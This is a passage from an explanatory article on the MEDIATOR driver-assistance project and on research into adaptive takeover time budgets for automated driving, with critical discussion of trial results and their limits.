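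That is a fall from about 4.7 seconds in seven minutes to 2.8 seconds. These figures include only the time after the 2-second buffer had run out, so participants looked away for longer. The median length of their longest period of distraction also fell, from 1.8 to 1.0 seconds. Fiorentino and colleagues consider this the more important result, because earlier research links the longest single glance to crash risk. Participants didn't become distracted less often.

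The comparison can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the displayed time budgets. It probably overstates the benefit over new European cars, which must have their own distraction warning. Participants also knew that someone else was driving, so they may have looked at the touchscreen more freely than they would in their own car.

In the seven-driver trial, the distraction warnings had no significant effect. Drivers complained of false alarms, and one who deliberately closed their eyes got no warning. With so few drivers, a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. But they were really driving, so the result is a reason to doubt that the 40% would carry over to ordinary cars.

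CORDIS also reports that MEDIATOR could have prevented 17,738 rear-end collisions outside towns in Germany in 2019. This estimate assumes the system would be 50% effective, and none of the trials measured its effect on crashes.

### Tired drivers and missed takeovers

MEDIATOR did not make the Linköping participants less sleepy. Their sleepiness ratings rose by about the same amount during the trip with both interfaces, and didn't change significantly after a fatigue warning. Both interfaces also gave an alert when the car left a motorway stretch where participants were allowed to sleep. Ratings were on average 0.57 points lower on the nine-point scale after this alert, but only 0.26 points lower among shift workers. Some of this drop had other causes, since ratings had begun to fall before the alert, as the car approached the city and traffic became denser.

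The interface did help people respond to planned changes. When the car needed to switch from a Level 3 mode to a Level 2 mode, the experimenter had to prompt 21 of just over 40 participants with the simpler interface and 8 with MEDIATOR. MEDIATOR helped much less when there was no advance notice. When the Level 2 mode failed suddenly before a roundabout, the experimenter had to prompt 40 participants with the simpler interface and 32 with MEDIATOR. The participants weren't controlling the car and had to use an unfamiliar lever or touchscreen, so real drivers would probably do better.

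Participants with MEDIATOR also felt better informed about when their responsibilities would change, but were no better at identifying what those responsibilities were. They were particularly unsure what they had to do and were allowed to do in the modes that let them look away or sleep.

A system that reports on both the car and the driver has to make clear which one each message is about. In an earlier test in Italy with 16 people, the display showed an eye and the word "degradata" (degraded) when the driver was supposedly drowsy. Some participants couldn't tell whether the message was about them or the car.

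Telling drivers how long the automation will last can also make them less attentive. One of the seven test drivers described the benefit of knowing that assisted driving would continue for 9 minutes: "Then I can just quickly look at my notifications on my phone". This would be reasonable at Level 3, but the car was at Level 2. The prediction was that Pilot Assist would stay available for 9 minutes, not that it would handle every hazard in that time. Showing drivers an accurate estimate of the car can therefore make them less ready to take over, so the two estimates are no longer independent.

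The project's researchers used simulators to study ways to keep drivers alert. Borowsky, Schwarz-Chassidim and colleagues report in *Results of the MEDIATOR driving simulator evaluation studies* that Level 2 drivers who played a trivia game stayed more aware of the situation than those who didn't. Physiological measurements and questionnaires showed no difference in fatigue, so the game may have kept drivers engaged without making them less tired. Notices about hazards on the road also helped, whether or not drivers played.

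In another of these studies, 88% of participants said they intended to use MEDIATOR in a future car, and 86% expected it to make roads safer. Older people were slightly more positive than younger ones, but in Linköping older participants tended to prefer the simpler interface. People liked the idea, but these ratings are weak evidence about safety.

### Time budgets adapted to the driver

MEDIATOR gave every driver the same 30-second notice, and the seven test drivers disagreed about it. One wanted 10 seconds at most because of all the beeping, while another wanted the handover to finish 15 seconds earlier. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, November 2025) proposes adapting the time budget to the driver. The car would predict the driver's takeover time and add a buffer for steering around the hazard without hurrying.

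They based the buffer on the 57-driver simulator experiment described earlier, in which the budget was always 7 seconds. After each takeover, drivers indicated how much more or less time they would have liked, up to 10 seconds either way. Adding this to the 7 seconds and subtracting the driver's takeover time gives the driver's preferred buffer. The median was 6.35 seconds for fast takeovers and 5.30 seconds for slower ones.

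The proposed rule is therefore

*B* = *D̂* + 6.35 seconds if *D̂* is at most 3 seconds, and

*B* = *D̂* + 5.30 seconds if it is longer,

where *D̂* is the predicted takeover time. A driver expected to take 2 seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one expected to take 5 would get 10.3.

Because of the sudden change at 3 seconds, a driver expected to need 4 seconds to take over gets slightly less time (9.3 seconds) than one expected to need exactly 3 (9.35 seconds). Using the straight line that Liang and colleagues also fitted to the preferred budgets would easily fix this. It sets the budget at 6.14 seconds plus 0.86 times the takeover time, so slower drivers always get more time.

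The rule came 13% closer on average than the fixed 7 seconds to the budgets that drivers preferred. This improvement is modest, and the comparison favoured the rule in two ways. The buffers came from the same drivers' preferences. Most drivers also wanted more than 7 seconds, so a longer fixed budget would have come closer too. Testing the rule on new drivers against the best fixed budget would show how much the adaptation itself contributes. The test also used takeover times measured afterwards, whereas a car would have to predict them before sending the request.

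Liang and colleagues also found that takeovers with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds were the smoothest and felt the safest. But every driver had a fixed time budget of 7 seconds, not an adaptive one, so a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds means that the driver took over within 1 to 2 seconds. Quick drivers may do better for other reasons, such as skill or an easier scene. Researchers would have to vary the time budget to find out whether a longer buffer helps slow drivers.

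The proposal also depends on the car detecting its limit early enough. The doctoral thesis that includes this work, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026), restricts the proposal to planned, low-urgency takeovers, such as the end of a motorway section, roadworks or severe weather that the car detects well in advance. If a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, the car has to respond by itself.

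The car's forecast also has to be precise. The rule gives a driver expected to take 5 seconds only about 2 seconds more than one expected to take 2 seconds. If the car misjudges the time until it reaches its limit by 3 seconds, the error is larger than those extra 2 seconds. A good map might be precise enough for a motorway exit, but probably not for the edge of a fog bank.

When the car can predict its limit 30 seconds ahead, as MEDIATOR often could, it can give every driver 30 seconds' notice, which is more than the rule would give almost anyone. Adapting the budget then mainly spares quick drivers an early alarm. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, who took 25.7 seconds, would get 31 seconds under the rule, about the same as MEDIATOR's notice.

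Adaptation could matter more for safety when the car has less warning. Suppose the car detects thick fog 12 seconds ahead, and the driver is absorbed in a film and will probably need 8 seconds to take over. The rule requires 13.3 seconds, so the car would have to gain the other 1.3 seconds by slowing down, as in the dust-cloud example.
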